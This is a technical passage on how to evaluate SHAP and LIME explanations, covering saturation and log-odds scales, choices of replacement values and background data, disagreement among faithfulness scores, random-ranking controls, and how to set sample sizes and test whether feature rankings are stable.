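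Delaunay audited language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Delaunay used KernelSHAP to explain the same model outputs twice, once on the probability scale and once on the log-odds scale. When the comprehensiveness score used probabilities, the two versions did not differ significantly (corrected p = 0.606). When it used log-odds, the log-odds version scored significantly better (p = 0.004).

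The second comparison somewhat favours the log-odds version, because it distributes the same quantity that the score measures. Its advantage was also uneven, since on the smallest model it scored higher in two of the four combinations of dataset and question and lower in the other two. Still, the two p-values show that changing only the scale of the score can change a reader's conclusion.

Tests with a planted rule show more directly how saturation hides differences between methods. Delaunay instructed the models to mark a routine medical note as urgent if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt", and kept the cases in which the model followed this rule. With a single code word, LIME, both versions of KernelSHAP and a method that removes one word at a time all ranked it first in every case. This result confirms that the methods work but cannot show which is best.

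When any one of three code words was enough, removing one left the probability almost unchanged. The one-at-a-time method placed only 64% of the code words in the top three, and LIME placed 57%. Both versions of KernelSHAP placed all of them there because they also evaluate coalitions in which the other code words are absent.

The scale mattered when Delaunay asked how the code words worked together. For each pair of words, the test compared their joint effect with the sum of their separate effects, which reveals whether either word is enough or both are necessary:

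| Rule | Correct on the probability scale | Correct on the log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two words | 82% | 100% |
| Any of three words | 57% | 89% |
| Both of two words | 100% | 92% |

Log-odds did slightly worse when the rule required both words, because they magnify trivial changes in probability near zero. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, a larger change than losing a finding caused in the medical example. No scale helps if removing words does not change the output. With three code words, a simpler version of the test, which removed words only from the full note, was correct in 4% of cases on either scale.

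An evaluator can detect saturation by counting the predictions near 0 or 1 and computing the score in both probabilities and log-odds. If the results differ, the choice of scale depends on the question. Probabilities are needed to judge whether a finding could change the decision, since a patient at 0.943 is still urgent, while log-odds are better for judging what evidence the model used. For removals from a single input, both scales put the effects in the same order, so a rank-based score does not depend on the scale. Biswas chose such a measure for image regions after finding that saturated outputs distorted the usual deletion score for deepfake detectors.

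### Checks that cannot fail

An explanation method will always pass a check that its own construction guarantees. KernelSHAP, for example, constrains its attributions to add up to the required total, so checking the sum cannot separate good explanations from bad. Across 3,240 explanations, Patel found a largest error of $2.2\times10^{-16}$, which is rounding error, and notes that this carries no information about stability. The sum also doesn't show whether an explanation is accurate. In the two-flag model, the attributions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ all add up to 1, although at most one of them can be right for a given background. An explanation estimated from a few sampled coalitions would pass the check, as would an exact one.

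Sarpong and Commey describe properties of this kind as theorems about a method rather than hypotheses about a dataset. An evaluation that awards points for additivity would therefore rank SHAP above LIME regardless of the predictions being explained, since LIME's coefficients are slopes and are not designed to satisfy it. The check is still useful for finding bugs. Xie and Al-Moubayed kept the check on for their neural probe and treated any failure as a programming error.

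Reference data can guarantee success in a less obvious way. In one of their tests, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited a sentence and asked whether SHAP's attributions could identify the features whose activation had changed. Suppose the background consists of the original sentence. For a linear probe, the attribution of feature $j$ is then

$$w_j\,(x_j^{\text{edited}}-x_j^{\text{original}}),$$

which is zero for every unchanged feature and nonzero for every changed feature with a nonzero weight. SHAP would pass with any nonzero weights, even random ones, because the background contains the answer.

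The unchanged features chosen for comparison can bias the test the other way. If the evaluator picks those with the largest global SHAP values, global SHAP will necessarily rank them high and seem to fail. Xie and Al-Moubayed avoided both problems by using the ordinary training background and choosing the unchanged features at random.

### Sentence pairs with a known answer

When a faithfulness score is close to zero on ordinary text, either the explanation is bad or the test is too insensitive to detect a good one. Xie and Al-Moubayed tried to separate these possibilities with pairs of sentences that differ in a known way. They made some pairs by taking a sentence with exactly one word from a list of positive and negative words and deleting that word. They made others by adding "it was" and a word from the list to the end of a sentence that had none.

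They first checked the readout, GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful", which should fall when a positive word is removed and rise when one is added. If the readout does not respond, the test cannot be used to judge any explanation. If it responds but the attributions miss the features involved, the explanation is more likely to be at fault. They measured how well attributions find those features with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that a changed feature has a larger attribution than an unchanged one, with 0.5 being chance level.

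| | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Readout moved in the right direction | 77% | 70% |
| AUROC, local SHAP | 0.520 | 0.792 |
| AUROC, global SHAP | 0.509 | 0.792 |
| AUROC, probe weights | 0.503 | 0.610 |
| Correlation with measured effects, local SHAP | 0.254 | 0.536 |

The insertion result shows that the test can detect something, so insensitivity alone cannot explain every low score in the study. But global SHAP, which does not depend on the sentence, did exactly as well as local SHAP, so the AUROC of 0.792 is not evidence that local SHAP responded to the particular word. All insertions have the same form and come at the end, so they probably change many of the same features, including some that respond to the phrase "it was" or the final full stop. Adding a neutral ending such as "it was Tuesday" would show how much of the score depends on sentiment.

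Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude from the deletion result that attributions detect the presence of an influence better than its absence. They suggest that deleting a word changes many features, each too little to detect. But the two edits also differ in position. The study reads activations only at the last position in the sentence, which is next to an inserted word but may be far from a deleted one.

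The choice of sentence to explain may matter too. The correlations with measured effects use attributions for the edited sentence. If the AUROC does as well, deletion puts SHAP at a disadvantage, because features that responded to the deleted word may be inactive in the edited sentence, and inactive features tend to have small attributions. Reversing the insertion pairs, so that the added ending is deleted, would keep the position and the words the same. Explaining the longer sentence in both directions would then show whether deletion itself is the problem.

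The readout moved the wrong way in 23% of deletions and 30% of insertions. A readout that worked in 54% of deletions and 40% of insertions, and moved in a random direction in the rest, would produce the same figures. These errors affect the correlations with measured effects, both here and on ordinary text, but not the AUROC, which depends only on changes in activation. The correlation of 0.254 for deletions could therefore be due to poor attributions, a noisy readout or both.

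The pairs also don't show why the readout fails. GPT-2 may not treat the edited word as a sign of sentiment, for example when "good" is deleted from "not good". Or it may detect the sentiment without becoming more likely to continue with "wonderful" than with "awful". Repeating the measurement with other opposite words would show how many of the failures depend on the choice of "wonderful" and "awful".

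## Tests of the faithfulness scores themselves

A faithfulness score has its own settings, and changing one can reverse a comparison between explanation methods. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) compared KernelSHAP, saliency and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on a small network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images. Saliency uses the slope of the network's output with respect to each pixel. LRP passes the output back through the network's layers and divides it among the pixels.

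They removed 28 pixels at a time from 1,000 images, highest attributions first, and computed the area under the deletion curve, so lower scores are better. The two columns differ only in what replaced the removed pixels:

| Method | Uniform noise | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP moved from last place to first, and KernelSHAP fell from second place to last. Both replacements are common in published work. The comparison has no error bars, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. LRP went from 5 points worse than saliency to almost 4 points better, which is less likely to be chance with 1,000 images.

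### What replaces a removed feature

Even for a linear model, the choice of replacement value can change which explanation scores higher. Suppose a lender's model raises the refusal probability by 0.01 for each month of the loan and by 0.10 for each late payment. An applicant wants a 24-month loan and has one late payment, while the averages are 22 months and 0.2 late payments. Replacing each feature by its average lowers the probability by 0.02 for duration and 0.08 for late payments. Replacing it by zero lowers the probability by 0.24 for duration and 0.10 for late payments. An explanation that ranks late payments first therefore scores higher than one that ranks duration first when the replacement is the average, but lower when it is zero.

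SHAP gives exactly these numbers if its background is the average applicant in one case and a row of zeros in the other. An evaluator who picks the replacement therefore also picks which background will score best. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. They argue that the prediction gap, the average change in output after changing the top-ranked features, can be made to reproduce SHAP or LIME exactly by choosing suitable changes, which gives the chosen explainer a perfect score.

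Both replacements in the lending example also create unrealistic inputs, since no one borrows for zero months or has 0.2 late payments. For images, Wickstrøm and colleagues point out that setting pixels to zero may change nothing if the background is already black. Noise does change those pixels, but the output may then fall because the image looks strange rather than because it has lost evidence. The problem grows along the curve as less of the original image remains. Stopping once the predicted class changes would avoid the least realistic inputs, but the stopping rule is another setting to choose.

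They also searched 18 combinations of settings for the one that most favoured each method over the other two. The combinations covered three replacements, three piece sizes, and attributions with or without normalisation. On chest X-rays, each of the three methods came first under at least one combination. On ImageNet photographs, saliency came first in every comparison they published.

The MNIST results suggest that piece size mattered less than the replacement. The search in favour of LRP ended with scores of 37.79 for LRP, 46.23 for saliency and 50.77 for KernelSHAP, about twice the scores in the blurring column. The search in favour of KernelSHAP ended with 12.07, 9.72 and 11.53, in the same order, about half the scores in the noise column. These ratios would be expected if the score adds up outputs over all steps, because halving the piece size doubles the number of steps. Part of the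 largest reported improvement for LRP on MNIST, from 25.20 to 7.86, therefore probably comes just from using fewer steps.

As a remedy, they propose ranking the methods under every combination and averaging the ranks, which prevents anyone from reporting only a favourable setting. Across all four datasets, the average rank was 0.29 for LRP, 0.31 for KernelSHAP and 0.41 for saliency; three equally good methods would each average 0.33. However, KernelSHAP's ranks had a standard deviation of 0.31, so its average hides large differences between settings. Some of the 18 combinations may also be irrelevant to the evaluator's question.

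Rawal and colleagues propose a score, AXE, that uses only real rows of data. For each explained case, the evaluator finds the rows most similar to it on the explanation's top-ranked features alone, then uses the model's outputs for those rows to guess the model's output for the case. An explanation scores well if the guesses are right. Rawal and colleagues report that AXE detected every attempt to disguise a discriminatory model by changing its behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

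AXE has the same weakness as conditional filling in SHAP. If two flags always match in the data, an explanation that cites the flag the model doesn't use still gets a perfect score.

### Scores that measure different things

Two scores can also disagree when they use the same replacement and contain no random error. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrote eight existing scores in a common form with three components:

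- the comparisons, meaning the changed inputs on which the evaluator runs the model;
- the assessment, meaning what counts as a favourable response to each changed input;
- the aggregation, meaning how the evaluator combines the assessments into one number.

Comprehensiveness measures the drop in output for one changed input, while a score based on the deletion curve can average the drops over many changed inputs. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of features and correlates the drop in output for each set with the sum of the removed features' attributions.

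They construct a small model to show that such choices matter. Rescaled to probabilities, with absent features set to zero, its outputs include:

| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 |
| 2, 3 | 0.35 |
| 3, 4 | 0.30 |
| 1, 4 | 0.25 |
| 1, 2 | 0.05 |

One explanation names features 2 and 3, and another names features 3 and 4. Their scores are:

| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
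|---|---|---|
| Features 2 and 3 | 1.00 − 0.35 = 0.65 | 1.00 − 0.25 = 0.75 |
| Features 3 and 4 | 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 1.00 − 0.05 = 0.95 |

Features 2 and 3 score higher on sufficiency because they support the prediction slightly better on their own, but features 3 and 4 score higher on comprehensiveness because the prediction nearly collapses without them.

Another score, infidelity, favors a third pair. It is the squared error when the attributions are used to predict how far the output falls after each change to the input. If each change removes a single feature, the output falls by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 for features 1 to 4, so an explanation with exactly these attributions has an infidelity of zero. Its top two features, 1 and 2, have the worst sufficiency (0.95) and the worst comprehensiveness (0.70) of the three pairs.

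Shanklin and colleagues distinguish this kind of disagreement from measurement error. Two noisy estimates of the same quantity should converge as the evaluator adds draws or cases, as two SHAP runs converge on their target quantity. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are different quantities, so they will not converge however much data the evaluator collects. They argue that faithfulness only requires an explanation to be accurate about the model and does not specify what the explanation means. For example, a list of two features could mean that they are enough for the prediction or that the prediction depends on them.

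Some choices can be either a source of measurement error or part of the question, depending on what the evaluator wants to know. One example is the reference used to replace removed features. Noise and blurring are both imperfect ways of removing the information in a patch, so if the evaluator wants to know what happens when the network loses that information, the difference between their results is measurement error. Blurring is part of the question if the evaluator wants to know how the network handles blurred photographs.

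Their main application is the notice in which US lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. They examine a procedure, developed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, that uses Shapley values relative to an approved applicant. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other features. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each feature, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons.

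Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would put credit history and credit use in the notice, but correcting both still lowers the log-odds by only 4. Correcting missed payments and either of the two interacting factors lowers the log-odds by 7, the largest joint effect of any pair. The three rules produce different notices from the same model, and each notice is best by its own rule. Shanklin and colleagues find that the notice's purpose supports using an applicant near the approval threshold as the reference, but doesn't determine how to treat the interaction.

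### Whether scores prefer faithful explanations

Researchers have tested the reliability of faithfulness scores since at least 2020. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, published that year by Tomsett and colleagues, used reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the paper found that scores for image explanations did not measure the same notion of fidelity. This is a reason not to treat such scores as interchangeable. Shanklin and colleagues also quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues that judged some fidelity scores too unreliable for real use.

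Agreement between scores is not enough to validate them, because two scores can share the same fault. A more direct test uses pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful. In 2022, Chan and colleagues introduced diagnosticity, the probability that a score $F$ prefers the more faithful explanation $u$ to the less faithful one $v$:

$$D=P\bigl(F(u)>F(v)\bigr).$$

Some tests of faithfulness scores use random attributions as the less faithful explanations. Random words would not make a sensible written explanation, so Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edited language models to create pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations. One edited model treats the singer Rihanna as a researcher, and another treats her as a lawyer. Both answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation that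 she is a researcher is faithful to the first model and unfaithful to the second.

Researchers tested seven faithfulness scores on fact-checking, analogies, counting objects and multi-step reasoning. All seven often failed to beat a random baseline. The result concerns explanations that language models write in sentences, so it does not show that deletion scores for SHAP or LIME fail too. The result also depends on the edits working as intended. The main experiments placed the altered facts in the prompt and used explanations that the researchers constructed to match those facts.

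Scores on a continuous scale did better than yes-or-no scores. Ties may account for part of that difference, because the diagnosticity formula counts a tie as a failure. Suppose a yes-or-no score ties on 60% of pairs, ranks the faithful explanation higher on 30% and ranks the unfaithful one higher on 10%. Its diagnosticity is 0.30, below the 0.50 of a continuous score that ranks pairs at random, even though it ranks pairs correctly three times as often as incorrectly. Reporting ties separately would show whether a low diagnosticity comes from ties or from wrong rankings.

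Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a specific reason why random attributions can beat real ones. They studied a version of sufficiency for language models that uses each word's attribution, between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that word. An explanation with higher attributions therefore keeps more of the text, and the model's output changes less. On film reviews, the results included:

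| Attributions | Words kept on average | Sufficiency score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 |

The random attributions scored best of the three because they kept about four times as many words. Huang and Chan corrected for this by raising all attributions to a power chosen so that every method kept the same expected share of words, and repeated the comparison for shares from 5% to 95%. After the correction, random attributions had the lowest average sufficiency score in both language models they tested.

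The same correction worked less well for comprehensiveness. Random attributions still scored better on average than three of the eight other methods in one language model and two in the other. The comparison doesn't show whether those methods rank words poorly or the score has a further problem. Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan introduced in the same paper, had the best average comprehensiveness in both models, so an independent replication would be useful.

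### Random rankings as a control

Deletion tests avoid the problem of unequal amounts of text if they remove the same number of features by the same rule for the random ranking as for the explanation's ranking. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, ran such a test on 5,964 shipments of medical supplies. They trained six types of model to predict whether a shipment went by air or by land and sea, and retrained each model 20 times for the explanation tests. Of the models' 47 inputs, 43 were yes-or-no indicators for the destination country and product type.

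For each model, they replaced the five highest-ranked features by their averages and measured how far the predicted probability moved. They compared this with removing features in 20 random orders:

| Ranking | Average change, in percentage points | Range over the six models | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 18.3 | 14.0 to 24.4 | 22.5% |
| LIME | 16.3 | 9.2 to 23.7 | 17.8% |
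| Random | 4.7 | 3.5 to 7.2 | 5.2% |

The smallest change in predictions from removing features selected by SHAP or LIME was larger than the largest change from removing random features. This comparison also partly addresses the problem of unnatural inputs. If the models were reacting only to the unnatural averaged values, removing random features should have changed the predictions about as much.

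Averages are especially unrealistic for indicators, because a shipment's Nigeria indicator can be 0 or 1 but not 0.12. Balfaqih and Arief therefore repeated the test with values drawn at random from the training data, which keeps every indicator at 0 or 1. The changes were 19.3 points for SHAP, 17.9 for LIME and 5.9 for random removal. SHAP's ranking beat all 20 random orders in each of the 120 combinations of model and retraining. An uninformative ranking would have a 1 in 21 chance of doing so in any one combination, so this result is very unlikely to be chance, even though the combinations share much of their data. The replacement values are still not fully realistic, because drawing each feature separately can give one shipment two destinations.

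Random removal is also a weak baseline with 47 features, most of which hardly matter. A random set of five misses all of a model's five most important features 55% of the time. A fixed list starting with quantity, value, price and weight would probably also beat random removal, without any information about the model, because most country indicators are zero for any given shipment. Comparing SHAP with such a list would show how much its explanations add to common sense.

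Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, used random attributions as a control for a different score. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those with an error within 15% of the best. This left 16 models that predict house prices in California and 27 that predict the quality of red wine. For 50 test inputs, they shifted each feature by the same amount and computed the rank correlation between the changes in output and the sizes of the attributions:

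| Attributions | House prices (8 features) | Wine quality (11 features) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.626 | 0.290 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.313 |
| Random | about 0 | about 0 |

Fifty inputs are enough to show that these correlations are above zero. If eight features are ranked at random, the correlation has a standard deviation of 0.38 for one input and about 0.05 for the average of 50 independent inputs. With eleven features, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.045, so even 0.290 is more than six standard deviations above chance.

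The study's other tests show that an explanation can rank features better than chance and still be a poor guide to how much each one matters. Between 26% and 33% of the features that the explainers treated as irrelevant noticeably changed the prediction or the explanation. The ratio between the top two attributions did not match the ratio between the two features' effects in 33% to 70% of cases.

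The two studies also reach different conclusions about models that are similarly accurate but have different explanations. In the freight data, the top-five lists of two models had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.44, or about three shared features. Balfaqih and Arief infer from the deletion test that such differences are real differences between the models. Spieker and colleagues tested this directly on pairs of models with different top features. If the differences are real, each model should respond more strongly than the other to its own top feature. This failed in 66% to 76% of pairs, close to the 75% expected if each of the two comparisons were a coin toss. They conclude that the differences often come from the explainer. The deletion test does not rule this out, because a ranking can contain enough important features to beat random removal and still have errors in its order.

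### Why beating random does not choose an explainer

SHAP scored higher than LIME in the freight study, and LIME scored higher than SHAP in the study of near-equal models. The tests themselves may be responsible. Take a linear model with three features, measured in standard deviations:

| Feature | Slope | Distance from average | Change if replaced by average | Change if shifted by one standard deviation |
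|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 |

SHAP with the average as its background returns the fourth column, and LIME without binning returns approximately the slopes. On a test that replaces features with their averages, SHAP has a rank correlation of +1 with the effects and LIME has −1. On a test that shifts every feature equally, these results are reversed, even though both explanations describe the model correctly.

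The freight test moved features to average or typical values, and the near-equal-model test shifted them all by the same amount. Each test therefore favoured the explainer that scored higher on it, although neither study checked whether this caused the difference in scores. SHAP and LIME values mean different things, and Balfaqih and Arief saw them disagree on a single shipment of test kits to Nigeria. For most models, SHAP gave the quantity a positive contribution and LIME gave it a negative coefficient.

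The freight study also used 10,000 model evaluations for each SHAP explanation but only 1,000 for each LIME explanation, so the extra evaluations could account for some of SHAP's lead. In the near-equal-model study, the gap between the two explainers on wine quality was only 0.023. With 50 paired inputs, an evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small only if the differences between the explainers had a standard deviation below about 0.06 across inputs. A sample that easily distinguishes both explainers from random attributions may be far too small to distinguish them from each other.

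## Choosing settings, sample sizes and controls

An analyst can choose some settings by measuring error but has to justify others by argument. A few reruns show whether 100 background rows are enough for Alice's explanation, but more reruns can't determine whether the lender should compare her with all applicants or only with approved ones. A careful analyst therefore starts by choosing the question, the model output and the background population. The analyst then runs a pilot to measure the error and uses the result to set the explainer's budget and the number of evaluation cases. The last steps are to run controls and write a full report.

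### Decisions that need an argument

The question comes first because the other settings follow from it:

| Question | Settings that fit it |
|---|---|
| Why did the model refuse Alice and approve others? | SHAP with approved applicants as the background |
| Does the model use a forbidden characteristic? | SHAP with independent filling and the audited population as the background |
| What does a feature reveal about decisions in the real population? | SHAP with conditional filling |
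| How does the output respond to small changes around Alice? | LIME centred on her, with binning off and a narrow kernel |

Some questions can be answered without SHAP or LIME. If Alice asks whether borrowing five hundred euros less would have helped, the lender can run the model with the smaller loan.

Sarpong and Commey see an attribution's dependence on the background as a fault only if researchers don't state which background they used, or if they present the result as the only correct attribution.

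The analyst then decides which output to explain, including the class and whether to use probability or log-odds, and freezes the model. Patel used a hash, a digital fingerprint of every tree's splits and leaf values, to verify that the model had not changed. The explainer should receive the same inputs as the deployed model.

LIME's kernel width is harder to justify. Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) point out in *Green LIME* that a strongly curved model needs a narrow kernel, but the user usually doesn't know how curved the model is, and the curvature can differ between regions. The analyst can start with a width based on the size of change the explanation should cover, then repeat the explanation over a range of defensible widths. If a coefficient changes sign within that range, as the savings coefficient did in the earlier two-feature example, the report should give both signs instead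 of one number.

All these choices belong in a file that the analyst writes before seeing results. Patel fixed the settings, metrics, thresholds and seeds this way. Without such a record, a reader can't rule out that the analyst tried many settings and kept the most favourable.

### The pilot and the number of background rows

A pilot explains a few typical cases using the same random steps as real use. For example, if each real explanation will draw its own background rows, each pilot run must also draw its own.

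Suppose that 100 rows give a standard error of 0.1 on the gap between Alice's two leading features, and that the lender wants 0.02. The error falls with the square root of the number of rows, so the lender needs

$$100\times\left(\frac{0.1}{0.02}\right)^2=2{,}500$$

rows. A true gap of 0.05 would then come out in the right order in more than 99% of runs. If the training set has fewer than 2,500 rows, the lender can use all of them, which removes the background error altogether.

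The formula squares the pilot's error estimate, so any error in that estimate produces a larger percentage error in the required number of rows. With five reruns, the 95% interval for that number would run from about 900 to 21,000. Computing the gap separately for each of the 100 background rows is more precise. The standard deviation of these 100 gaps, divided by 10, estimates the standard error. If the gaps are roughly normal, the interval shrinks to between 1,900 and 3,400 rows.

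The lender also has to check that the error comes from the background rows. It can measure the coalition error alone by rerunning the explainer with the rows fixed and only the coalitions redrawn. If the coalition error is 0.03, using 2,500 rows would reduce the total error only to 0.036, and no number of rows would reduce it to 0.02.

For a fixed number of model evaluations, the sum $\sigma^2/K+c/n$ from the theory of SHAP is smallest when its two terms are equal. With 60,000 evaluations, $\sigma^2=1$ and $c=4$, the best split is about 122 rows and 490 coalitions per row, which gives an error (the square root of the sum) of 0.13. Using 40 rows and 1,500 coalitions per row takes the same number of evaluations and gives an error of 0.17.

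### Lower SHAP error for the same cost

Better sampling can reduce both parts of the error. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) changed KernelSHAP to draw coalitions according to their leverage scores, which measure how much each row of the regression can influence the fit. They proved that all coalitions of the same size have the same score, and that the scores for each size add up to the same total. The software can therefore pick a size uniformly at random, then pick a random coalition of that size.

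With sixteen features, 13% of Leverage SHAP's draws keep or omit exactly one feature, compared with 32% of KernelSHAP's. Coalitions of eight features make up 6.7% of the draws instead of 3.8%. In tests on eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the SHAP library's optimised KernelSHAP. The advantage was largest when there were many features relative to the number of samples, or when the coalition values were noisy.

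Their theorem bounds the regression's misfit, which is the squared error that remains when a sum of attributions predicts the coalition values. With a number of evaluations roughly proportional to $d\log d$, the misfit is, with high probability, at most slightly larger than that of the exact Shapley values. This also bounds the error in the attributions, and the bound is tighter for models with few interactions because their misfit is small to begin with. The theorem does not give the constants, so a user cannot calculate a sample size from it and still needs a pilot run. It also takes the coalition values as given, so the user still has to choose the background.

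Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, reduce the background error instead. Their method is "compress then explain" (CTE), which the study of repeated SHAP runs also tested. It selects the background rows with an algorithm called kernel thinning. They report that CTE often matches the error of random rows with a third to a half of the model evaluations. If this held for Alice, about 830 to 1,250 selected rows could replace the 2,500 random ones.

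CTE doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, as Hwang and colleagues found, and the user still has to decide which population to compress.

### How many copies LIME needs

Theory gives little practical help in choosing LIME's sample size. *GLIME* (2023), which introduces a reworked version of LIME, also proves a theorem about ordinary LIME on inputs whose pieces are either present or absent. The number of altered copies of the input that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to $d^5\,2^{4d}e^{4/\sigma^2}$, where $d$ is the number of pieces and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. Going from ten pieces to eleven multiplies this number by about 26. It is enough even in the worst case but usually far more than necessary, so an analyst has to measure the error for each case.

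Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, built this measurement into the algorithm. Their version of LIME selects features one at a time, each time adding the feature that correlates most strongly with the part of the output that the line doesn't yet account for. Sampling error can put the wrong feature first, so S-LIME tests each choice:

1. Draw $n$ copies, query the model and start selecting features.
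2. At each step, take the two strongest candidates and compute the difference between their correlations, $\hat\Delta$, and its standard error $s$.
3. Accept the leader if $\hat\Delta>Z_\alpha\sqrt2\,s$, where $Z_\alpha$ is 1.64 for $\alpha=0.05$.
4. Otherwise compute the test's p-value $p$, draw a new set of $n'=n\,(Z_\alpha/Z_p)^2$ copies and start again.

The factor $\sqrt2$ accounts for the sampling error of a second run, because the test is whether that run would choose the same feature. With 1,000 copies and a p-value of 0.20, the next round uses about 3,800 copies. With a p-value of 0.40, it would need 42,000. Two equally important features could keep the algorithm running forever, so the user sets a maximum. When S-LIME reaches it, it finishes without testing, and the result should be marked as an unconfirmed ranking.

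Zhou and colleagues tested S-LIME on a network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs. For one patient, only 37% of pairs of ordinary LIME runs agreed on the leading feature, while all S-LIME runs did. But ordinary LIME used 1,000 perturbed copies and S-LIME could use up to 100,000, so much of the improvement may come from the larger sample. S-LIME's practical advantage is that it adds copies only when a case needs them. It controls only sampling variation, and Zhou and colleagues explicitly leave the kernel and other design choices to the user.

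Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, put an interval around each attribution instead. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, treat the difference between the model's output and the fitted line as random noise. Bayesian regression then turns the size of that noise into a 95% credible interval for each coefficient. A small pilot of $S$ copies also predicts how many more are necessary:

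$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2}-S,$$

where $s^2$ is the line's weighted mean squared error, $\bar\pi$ the average weight of a copy and $W$ the desired precision. For $S=200$, $s^2=0.01$, $\bar\pi=0.5$ and $W=0.02$, the formula gives 568 more copies. Slack and colleagues call $W$ the width of the interval, but the formula sets $W/1.96$ equal to one standard deviation, so $W$ is the distance from the estimate to either end. A user who enters the full width gets a total sample only a quarter as large as necessary. The factor 4 also assumes that each feature is present in half of the copies. With LIME's quartile bins the share is a quarter, and the factor should be about 5.3.

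The 95% intervals computed from 100 samples contained the estimate from 10,000 samples 91% to 97% of the time for BayesLIME and 88% to 98% for BayesSHAP. BayesSHAP's intervals were too narrow on both tabular datasets. For images of the digit 4, the predicted number of extra samples needed ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest precision and from 200 to 20,000 at tighter ones. A single sample size would therefore be larger than necessary for some cases and far too small for others.

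An interval can be narrow even when the neighbourhood is unsuitable, as the cubic model illustrates. Similarly, BayesSHAP's intervals leave out the error from sampling background rows if the background stays fixed.

Two other approaches need fewer copies because they add information or choose the copies better. *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) averages LIME's estimate with a prior estimate, such as one from a similar case or another explanation method. Repeated runs then agree more, partly because they share the same prior. If LIME's estimates average −0.03 and an equally weighted prior is 0.10, the combined estimates will average 0.035, with half the spread but the wrong sign. Stadler and colleagues instead use the statistical theory of experimental design to choose the copies that are most informative about the line, since many random copies lie too far away to carry any weight.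 This reduces the number of model evaluations, but the user must still define the neighbourhood.

### When a ranking is settled

An analyst who wants to report a ranking needs to know whether its order would survive unlimited sampling. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, provide tests for this. They first compare the top-ranked feature with every lower one. If the attributions have equal standard errors $\sigma$, this comes down to an ordinary two-sided test against the runner-up, with

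$$p=2\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\phi_1-\hat\phi_2}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)\right].$$

At the 10% level, the leader must be at least $2.3\,\sigma$ ahead. If it passes, the analyst applies the same test to second place, and so on until a place fails. The probability that all the places that passed are correct is at least 90%. The analyst doesn't need a separate correction for the number of features, because the test already accounts for having picked the leader from the data.

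A second procedure tests only whether the $K$ highest-ranked features belong in the top $K$, in any order. Both procedures assume that the attributions are unbiased, normally distributed and independent. KernelSHAP attributions are slightly dependent because they are computed from the same coalitions, but in Goldwasser and Hooker's experiments the tests remained valid and were somewhat conservative.

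An analyst can't keep sampling until such a test passes, because each check is another chance of a false positive. Ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level raise the overall rate to about 19%. S-LIME retests after every failure, so its $\alpha$ is not a strict error rate. Goldwasser and Hooker use a sequential test, which compares how well the data fit the observed order and the alternatives. With error rates of 10% for false confirmations and 20% for missed ones, sampling continues until the observed order fits at least 8 times as well as the alternatives, or less than about 0.22 times as well. Another of their algorithms calculates how many samples are needed for each pair of features whose order is unclear.

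These guarantees cover only the sources of randomness that the standard errors account for. If the standard errors account for the random sampling of coalitions but the 100 background rows stay fixed, the test confirms the ranking only for those rows, not for the whole population.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Patel's settings show how quickly the cost grows. With 1,500 coalitions, 40 background rows, 120 people and three repeats, KernelSHAP needs

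$$1{,}500\times40\times120\times3=21.6\text{ million}$$

model evaluations for one condition. At Patel's speed of about 2.5 seconds per explanation, that takes 15 minutes on a single processor. The full experiment had nine conditions.

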